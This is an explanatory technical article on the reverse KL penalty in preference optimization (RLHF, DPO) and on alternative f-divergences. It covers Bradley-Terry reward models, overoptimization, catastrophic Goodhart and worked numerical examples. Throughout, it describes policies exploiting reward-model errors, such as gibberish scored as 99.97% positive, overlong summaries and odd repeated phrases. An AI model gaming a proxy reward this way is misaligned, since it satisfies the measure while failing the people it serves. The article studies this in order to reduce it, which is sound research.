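# Alternatives to the reverse KL penalty in preference optimization

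## What is the penalty in preference optimization, and what is it for?

Preference optimization trains a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers do this after training the model to predict the next fragment of text (a token) across a very large corpus and fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. Usually a second network learns from the comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. The scores are estimates and contain errors, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from the model it started as. The usual penalty is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

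The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The language model is a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model from which tuning starts, usually the fine-tuned one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used to tune a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Its KL penalty comes from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for generated music and dialogue. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective and the same reason for it: a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

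### From comparisons to a reward

People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but found that good labelers used the scale differently and that scores drifted during training, so they asked for comparisons instead.

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

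P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. To train a reward model, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the one the labeler rejected. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, which will matter later.

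The reward model produces a *proxy reward*, which differs from the *true reward*, the quality it is meant to measure. Some of the difference comes from noise in the labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model with known rewards, and 33.6% of the labels favored the option with the lower reward. Other errors are systematic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained on that reward can raise its score by writing longer summaries.

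### Reward minus penalty

The tuning step looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π, D is a divergence between the tuned policy and the reference, and β is the *regularization strength*. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Under reverse KL, D is KL(π‖π_ref), the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the tuned policy itself produces.

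This makes the penalty easy to compute. For each sampled response, the training code subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward and passes the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO). A response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so implementations typically apply the penalty at each token and add the reward at the last one. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference. In some experiments they adjusted β during training, raising it when the measured divergence exceeded a target and lowering it when the divergence fell below the target. One can also set a budget K and maximize reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K, as Aouad and colleagues do. β is then the multiplier that enforces the budget.

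Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It works like an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability over many responses), which discourages collapse onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant, because labelers judged only whether a continuation sounded positive or descriptive. When they removed it, the policy wrote gibberish that an automatic sentiment classifier scored as 99.97% positive.

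### The best policy under reverse KL

With reverse KL the best policy has a closed form. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Since r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Divide it by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and define

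π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt). The policy appears only in the KL term, which is never negative and reaches zero only when π = π_opt. The optimum is therefore π_opt, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by exp(reward/β). This reweighting is called *exponential tilting*.

Suppose the reference policy gives 50% to a dull answer with proxy reward 0, 49% to a good answer with proxy reward 1, and 1% to a bad answer that the reward model overrates at 5. With β = 2, the optimal policy gives them 35%, 56.5% and 8.5%. With β = 1, it gives them 15%, 40% and 45%. The optimal policy approaches the reference as β grows, and concentrates on the answer with the highest proxy reward as β shrinks to zero. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward.

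Nobody can compute Z for real text, because there are too many possible responses to sum over. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, continuations ran to 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 possibilities. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the optimum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy. Aouad and colleagues approximated the optimum more directly by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by the exponential of the proxy reward.

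### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round Z. Take logarithms of the formula for π_opt and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any reward is thus a log ratio between its own optimal policy and the reference, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Put the policy under training, π, in the place of π_opt, and the probability of a labeler's choice contains nothing that developers cannot compute. Maximizing that probability over the dataset gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the average over preference pairs of

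−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implied reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In their tests of sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat PPO.

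DPO includes the penalty without writing it as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of π_ref. More specifically, the loss uses the logarithm of the ratio between the policy and π_ref because its derivation starts from reverse KL. Starting from a different divergence would replace that logarithm with another function.

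### Density ratios and f-divergences

Penalties are easier to compare when all are written in terms of the *density ratio*, u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). A response with u = 1 is as likely as it was before tuning, and one with u = 10 is ten times as likely. The average of u over responses sampled from the reference policy is always 1.

Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The *f-divergence* is the average of f(u) under the reference policy:

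D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) f(u)

The divergence is never negative because f is convex. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, since the factor u turns an average under π_ref into an average under π. Choosing f(u) = −log u keeps the average under π_ref and gives *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π).

For each unit of probability, a small increase in a response's probability adds r to the objective and subtracts β f′(u), so the derivative f′ determines how much reward a given density ratio requires. It is therefore also called the *link function*. The table follows *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2023), except in the chi-squared row.

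| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) |
| α-family, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 |

Adding a constant to f′, such as the 1 added to log u, doesn't change the divergence. It corresponds to adding a multiple of (u − 1) to f, and u − 1 averages zero under the reference. Multiplying f by a constant does change the penalty. Wang and colleagues write chi-squared without the ½, so the same β gives twice the penalty in their notation as it does here. The Jensen-Shannon row is also twice the usual textbook quantity.

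Papers differ on which α values correspond to reverse and forward KL in the α-family. In the table's formula, α near 0 gives reverse KL and α near 1 gives forward KL. Other papers swap α and 1 − α, so α = 1 gives reverse KL. Chi-squared also belongs to the family, at α = −1 in the table's version and α = 2 in the other. Comparing α values across papers therefore requires checking which value gives reverse KL in each.

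### What goes wrong

*Overoptimization* occurs when the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The made-up case above is an example if the overrated answer has a true reward of 0 and the other two scores are right. The average proxy reward rises from 0.54 under the reference to 0.99 at β = 2 and 2.64 at β = 1, while the average true reward rises from 0.49 to 0.57 and then falls to 0.40.

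Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in human judgments when they trained policies at a range of penalty strengths. Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. One heavily optimized policy summarized a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The phrase "stubbornly postponees" also appeared in its summaries of posts about a landlord, an employee and a job-seeker.

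*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. Overoptimization arises because the preference data cover only some possible responses, and tuning moves the policy towards others, on which the reward model has not been tested.

Human labels are too expensive for tracing the whole curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxies on its labels and found that the gold score rose and then fell as they optimized against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to study how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, which assumes normally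 distributed true rewards, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of the dataset size. Their measurements, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the predicted dependence on data well. However, they selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training policies, so the budget rule is still untested in an actual tuning run.

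Critics of reverse KL make two complaints, which correspond to the two reasons Stiennon and colleagues gave for using it. One is that the penalty doesn't stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Huang and colleagues argue that it is too weak to prevent this, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it improved the gold score no more than stopping training early would have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train no separate reward model, including DPO.

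The other complaint is that tuning under reverse KL narrows the range of outputs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its "mode-seeking" character, its tendency to concentrate on a few likely responses. Rafailov and colleagues had recommended the same penalty partly because it preserves diversity. The formula for π_opt gives some support to both views. At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. But if their rewards differ by Δr, the optimal policy multiplies their reference odds by exp(Δr/β), so when β is small, even a trivial difference in reward greatly changes the odds.

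The policy can narrow even when the reward has no errors. In the made-up case, if we correct the overrated answer's reward to its true value of 0, so that every reward is correct, and set β to 0.1, the policy still puts more than 99.99% of its probability on the good answer.

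## How does a reverse KL penalty let reward errors through?

Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and a logarithm grows slowly. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a one-in-a-million chance and tuning raises it to 1%. The density ratio is 10,000, but its logarithm is only 9.2, and that figure counts for only 1% of the average. More generally, take a policy that copies the reference except that it produces one rare response a fraction p of the time. If the reference gave that response a much smaller probability q, the divergence is about

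p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the response had been a thousand times rarer to begin with, it would be 0.15 nats. At β = 1, the change improves the objective when the reward model scores the response more than 8 points above the average answer in the first case, and more than 15 in the second. Making the response a thousand times rarer therefore raises the required margin by only 7 points.

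The optimal policy multiplies a response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1 and this factor can't exceed exp(R/β). A rare response with the top score comes close to that limit when most other responses score near zero. For R = 5, the limit is 148 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.25. If the rare response has probability q under the reference policy, it begins to dominate once β falls to R/log(1/q), where q exp(R/β) = 1. With R = 5, that is β = 0.36 for a one-in-a-million response and 0.24 for a one-in-a-billion response.

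In one version of an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives 50% probability to a safe answer with reward 0.5, 40% to a poor answer with reward 0, and 5% to each of two rare answers, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. Neither rare answer appears in the preference data, so the fitted reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare answer 94% probability, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 under the reference to 0.03. Raising β to about 0.55, the best choice, increases the average only to 0.34, whereas always giving the safe answer would earn 0.50. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which DPO does badly at every β, either because it overoptimizes or because it stays too close to the reference.

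### Catastrophic Goodhart

The rewards in these examples have an upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when errors can be arbitrarily large. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A quantity X is *heavy-tailed* if, for every s > 0,

exp(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are one example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

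They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as ε shrinks. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

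The proof constructs the policy from a threshold t and a constant c. It raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeps their relative proportions, and scales down the probability of all other responses by a common factor. The high-scoring responses then contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original total probability of those responses. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. The result carries over to language models because a model builds its response by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any reweighting of the texts, there is a policy that produces it.

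For example, suppose c = 10 and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The average error is then 1.5.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under the reference | Chance after reweighting | Average error after reweighting | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |

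The policy selects on the error alone, so if the error is independent of the true reward, the average true reward does not change. If c also grows slowly with t, the average error rises without limit while the divergence still shrinks. Kwa and colleagues plot such a case for a distribution whose tail falls off at the same rate as this one's.

No choice of β rules these policies out. In the last row, the penalty is 0.02β and the gain is 15, and a higher threshold makes the penalty even smaller. The closed form for the optimal policy also fails, because Z, the average of exp(U/β) under the reference, is infinite for every β. The chi-squared divergence limits a policy's average error whenever the error has finite variance. It would be about 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 in the three rows.

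### Why light tails help

If the error had an exponential tail, with P(X > x) = exp(−x), the same three reweightings would have KL divergences of 9.7, 9.9 and 10.0 nats, so raising the threshold would no longer reduce the divergence.

Aouad and colleagues use a short argument for the true reward that gives the exact limit on the average of a normal distribution, and it also applies to a normally distributed error. Let X have mean zero and standard deviation σ under the reference. For any policy within K nats and any s > 0, a standard inequality says that the average of sX under the policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(sX) under the reference. For a normal distribution that logarithm is s²σ²/2, so the average of X is at most K/s + sσ²/2. Choosing s to minimize this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K). At 0.15 nats, the average error can therefore rise by at most 0.55 standard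 deviations. With a heavy tail, the average of exp(sX) is infinite for every s, so the inequality gives no limit. The average error can still be large when the tails are light, since a policy 10 nats from the reference could accumulate an average error of 4.5 standard deviations.

Whether a reverse KL penalty lets reward errors through depends on how the error X relates to the true reward V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true reward under the optimal policy grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. This is plausible because the formula for the optimal policy contains exp((V + X)/β), which equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When V and X are independent and Z is finite, tuning therefore shifts V exactly as it would if the reward contained no error, and the only harm from the error is extra KL divergence that doesn't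 raise V.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice, and they show with a counterexample that the result easily fails without it. The counterexample uses a simpler kind of optimization, which keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. Let the true reward V follow a standard normal distribution. Let the error be zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The error then averages zero at every value of V and has a light tail. But the responses that clear a very high threshold are nearly all mediocre ones with huge errors, so the average true reward returns to zero. They also show that, under some further conditions, heavy-tailed error makes this kind of optimization fail. Reverse KL can't be the whole cause, since this optimization involves no KL penalty.

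### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but may still be light-tailed.

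Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2. By the formula at the start of this section, a policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The theorem requires the opposite, a large gain in reward for a small divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and two models from 2023 are a small sample.

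There are other reasons to treat the theorem as a worst case. It shows that harmful policies exist within a small KL distance, but not that training finds them. Reinforcement learning improves on responses it has sampled, and a run that samples a few million responses is unlikely to include a one-in-a-trillion one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might let the true reward grow too. Capping the reward also prevents the problem, although a cap can misstate the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as for an agent that trades stocks. They are more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme is an easy way to raise it further, and the policy loses little proxy reward if its ordinary answers get worse.

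### The gold-model experiments of 2022

The light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured don't by themselves explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues saw in trained policies. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most of the policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

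They measured distance as d = √KL(π‖π_ref) and found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at log d = a/b − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

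One of their examples is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Of 100 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and the gold score for this one recovered with 30,000 samples.

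Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but they varied its strength in a separate experiment with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without one, but the same gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. They warned that the result could be sensitive to the training settings, or hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, and this seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not identify.

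Independent noise in the proxy would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly think that error and true reward are dependent, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

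### Later evidence on the penalty

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contradicts the 2022 result. It states that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, although training may need more steps to reach that distance.

Later experiments offer only indirect evidence on this. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO with a KL penalty produced answers that beat human-written ones 40.2% of the time, at 9.2 nats from the reference. Without the penalty, the win rate was 7.2% at 192.6 nats. The penalty clearly prevented much damage, but the two policies ended at such different distances from the reference that early stopping might have done the same. The experiment also tested a pessimistic reward model, which gives low scores where it has little data. A policy trained on that reward without a penalty won 40.8% of the time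 at 114 nats, and adding the penalty lowered its win rate to 36.0%. In this case, moving far from the reference did no harm because the reward was still reliable there.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports similar evidence. With KL penalties of several strengths, the gold reward rose only while the policy stayed near the starting policy. A method that modeled where the proxy reward model had training data moved further from the starting policy without overoptimizing. These results suggest that KL distance is a poor guide to where the reward model is reliable.

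A larger β reduces the damage from reward errors but also limits real gains. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), penalties above a certain strength held back the reward late in training, and a coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tuned Qwen3 models to write stories, using a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. As β was lowered from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose, with one small reversal, from about 380 to more than 1,100 on an Elo scale (used to rank chess players). Those runs ended at step 260. In a longer run at β = 0.02, with a proxy judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

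## What policy does each divergence produce from the same reward?

Under reverse KL, the policy can greatly raise the probability of rare, overrated responses because the link function, the logarithm, rises slowly. A divergence with a different link function produces a different policy from the same reward. The policies differ most on responses whose probability rises far above its reference value or falls almost to zero.

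### The general solution

Fix one prompt again and look for the probabilities that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The probabilities must sum to one and none can be negative. Lagrange's method adds a multiplier λ for the first constraint and a multiplier κ(y) ≥ 0 for each response under the second. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β f′(u) − λ + κ(y) = 0

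For every response, either π(y) or κ(y) has to be zero. So wherever the policy gives a response any probability,

β f′(u) = r(y) − λ

The penalty for giving a response a little more probability therefore equals its reward minus a threshold λ, which is the same for every response to the prompt. A response whose reward is too low to satisfy this equation at any positive probability gets zero probability. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) derived the optimum this way for bandits (problems with a single choice and no later steps), and Wang and colleagues did so for language models.

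Solving for u means inverting the link function:

| Divergence | Density ratio u at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Forward KL | β/(λ − r) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(2 exp((λ − r)/β) − 1) |
| α-family, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − α(r − λ)/β)^(−1/α) |
| Chi-squared | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 where that is negative |

The ratio is exponential in the reward under reverse KL, linear in it under chi-squared, and inversely proportional to the distance between the reward and λ under forward KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives a similar list but defines chi-squared without the ½, so it has 2β where the table has β. It also omits the cut-off at zero, so its chi-squared formula holds only when β is large enough that the cut-off affects no response. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) includes the cut-off.

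λ takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under reverse KL, it comes out of the exponential as a constant factor, which is the familiar division by Z. This works for no other divergence, because only an exponential turns a shift in the reward into a constant factor. Wang and colleagues first write the general optimum with a division by Z, then correctly rewrite it with λ inside the inverse link. Under chi-squared, λ is the average reward under the reference policy, provided no response hits the cut-off. Under forward KL, one has to solve for λ numerically. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt still leaves the policy unchanged, since λ rises by that amount.

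When rewards differ by much less than β, every divergence in the table except Jensen-Shannon produces nearly the same policy. Their link functions all have slope 1 at u = 1, so the density ratio is about 1 + (r − average reward)/β. Jensen-Shannon's link function has slope ½ there, so the same β restrains the policy half as much.

### How far can a probability move?

For larger differences, the policy depends on the range of the link function. As u falls to zero, the links for reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-family all go to minus infinity. Any reward, however low, therefore corresponds to a positive density ratio, and the policy can still produce every response that the reference policy can. The chi-squared link falls only to −1, so the policy gives zero probability to any response whose reward is more than β below λ. Adding some reverse KL to chi-squared prevents this.

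The links for reverse KL and chi-squared rise without limit as u grows. The forward KL link, −1/u, stays below 0, the Jensen-Shannon link below log 2, and the α-family link below 1/α. In these cases, the penalty for adding more probability approaches an upper limit. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* shows that λ must therefore stay above the highest reward minus β times the link's upper limit. For forward KL, that limit is 0, so λ is always above the highest reward.

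Under forward KL, if the reward model badly overrates one response, λ must rise with that response's reward. The density ratio of every other response, β/(λ − r), then shrinks, and the overrated response gains all the probability they lose. Its probability under the reference barely matters here, which is why a link that is bounded above cannot limit the effect of a large reward error.

The formulas also give exact limits on the density ratio u. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Since u averages 1 under the reference and never falls as the reward rises, it is at least 1 for the response with the highest reward. Under forward KL, λ therefore exceeds the highest reward by at most β, so u is at least β/(β + R) for the response with the lowest reward. Similar arguments give the rest of this table.

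| Divergence | Lowest possible u | Highest possible u |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | exp(−R/β) | exp(R/β) |
| Forward KL | β/(β + R) | no limit if β ≤ R |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(2 exp(R/β) − 1) | no limit if β ≤ 1.44R |
| Chi-squared | 0 if β ≤ R | 1 + R/β |

With R = 5 and β = 1, forward KL keeps every response at a sixth or more of its original probability but sets no upper limit. Chi-squared lets no response become more than six times as likely, but it can reduce a response's probability to zero. Reverse KL sets loose limits in both directions, keeping each response between 1/148 and 148 times its original probability. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the upper limit for chi-squared to only 21 times the original probability, compared with the 485 million times found earlier for reverse KL.

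The size of the chi-squared penalty shows the same contrast. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses the identity 2D + 1 = Σ π²/π_ref, where D is the divergence, so raising a rare response from probability q to p produces a divergence of about p²/(2q). In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response raised to 1%, that is 50. At β = 1, the change improves the objective only if the reward model scores the response 5,000 points above the average, compared with 8 under reverse KL. If the response were a thousand times rarer, the required margin would be 5 million points under chi-squared and 15 under reverse KL.

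The link function also determines how sensitive the policy is to small errors in the reward. With λ fixed, raising a response's reward by a small amount δ increases its probability by a fraction of about δ/β under reverse KL, uδ/β under forward KL, and δ/(uβ) under chi-squared. Under forward KL, the responses that the policy already favors are therefore the most sensitive to further error.

This sensitivity appears in a theorem by Wu and colleagues about online training, in which the policy collects new comparisons as it learns. They add up how far each round's policy falls short of the best one on the regularized objective. They prove that this total grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any divergence whose link can be inverted and is undefined at u = 0. The bound is proportional to the largest sensitivity of any response, which is 1 for reverse KL and the largest density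 ratio of any response for forward KL. The theorem does not cover plain chi-squared, because its link is defined at zero.

A penalty can keep every response possible and still leave some of them very unlikely. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies models that learn from automatically checked answers, and groups their solutions into strategies. It proves that if one strategy's reward exceeds the next best by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum under a KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty puts nearly all its probability on that strategy. Under reverse KL, for example, if two strategies start out equally likely and one's reward is higher by 5β, that one gets 99.3% of their combined probability. In the paper's experiments on Qwen and Phi models, runs with either penalty eventually lost accuracy abruptly, as did runs without one. Applying the theorem to those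 runs requires further assumptions about how training behaves, so the experiments are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

### Three answers, one of them overrated

This example is calculated from the formulas above and is not a published result. The dull, good and bad answers keep their proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 5 and their true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 from the earlier case, but the reference policy now gives them probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. The average true reward therefore equals the probability of the good answer, which is 0.39 under the reference policy.

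Take chi-squared at β = 1. The average proxy reward under the reference is 0.39 + 0.05 = 0.44, so λ = 0.44 and the density ratios are 0.56, 1.56 and 5.56. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.34, 0.61 and 0.06. Exponential tilting, the rule for reverse KL, gives 0.19, 0.34 and 0.47. Under forward KL, λ has to satisfy

0.60/λ + 0.39/(λ − 1) + 0.01/(λ − 5) = 1

The solution is λ = 5.013, barely above the top reward, and the policy is 0.12, 0.10 and 0.78.

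The same β restrains the policy by different amounts under different divergences, so comparing them at a single β would be unfair. The table therefore also gives the best β for each penalty. Probabilities are listed in the order dull, good, bad.

| Penalty | Policy at β = 1 | Best β | Policy at best β | Average true reward at best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.19, 0.34, 0.47 | 1.85 | 0.42, 0.47, 0.11 | 0.472 |
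| Forward KL | 0.12, 0.10, 0.78 | 6.1 | 0.55, 0.42, 0.04 | 0.418 |
| Chi-squared | 0.34, 0.61, 0.06 | 0.44 | 0, 0.89, 0.11 | 0.886 |

Jensen-Shannon does only slightly better than forward KL, with a best true reward of 0.428 at β of about 9.

At their best settings, reverse KL and chi-squared each give the bad answer a probability of about 11%. Chi-squared does better because it moves all of the dull answer's probability elsewhere, mostly to the good answer, while reverse KL leaves the dull answer with 42%. Lowering β further under reverse KL would move more probability away from the dull answer, but most of it would go to the bad one.

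Zhang and Ba show that any f-divergence penalty gives the same policy as a reverse KL penalty with a transformed reward. For forward KL, the transformed reward is −β log(λ − r) plus a constant, which is convex and so stretches differences among high rewards. At β = 1, the good answer's lead over the dull one shrinks from 1 point to 0.22, while the bad answer's lead over the good one grows from 4 points to 5.75. For chi-squared, the transformed reward is β log u, which is concave, and the same two leads become 1.02 and 1.27.

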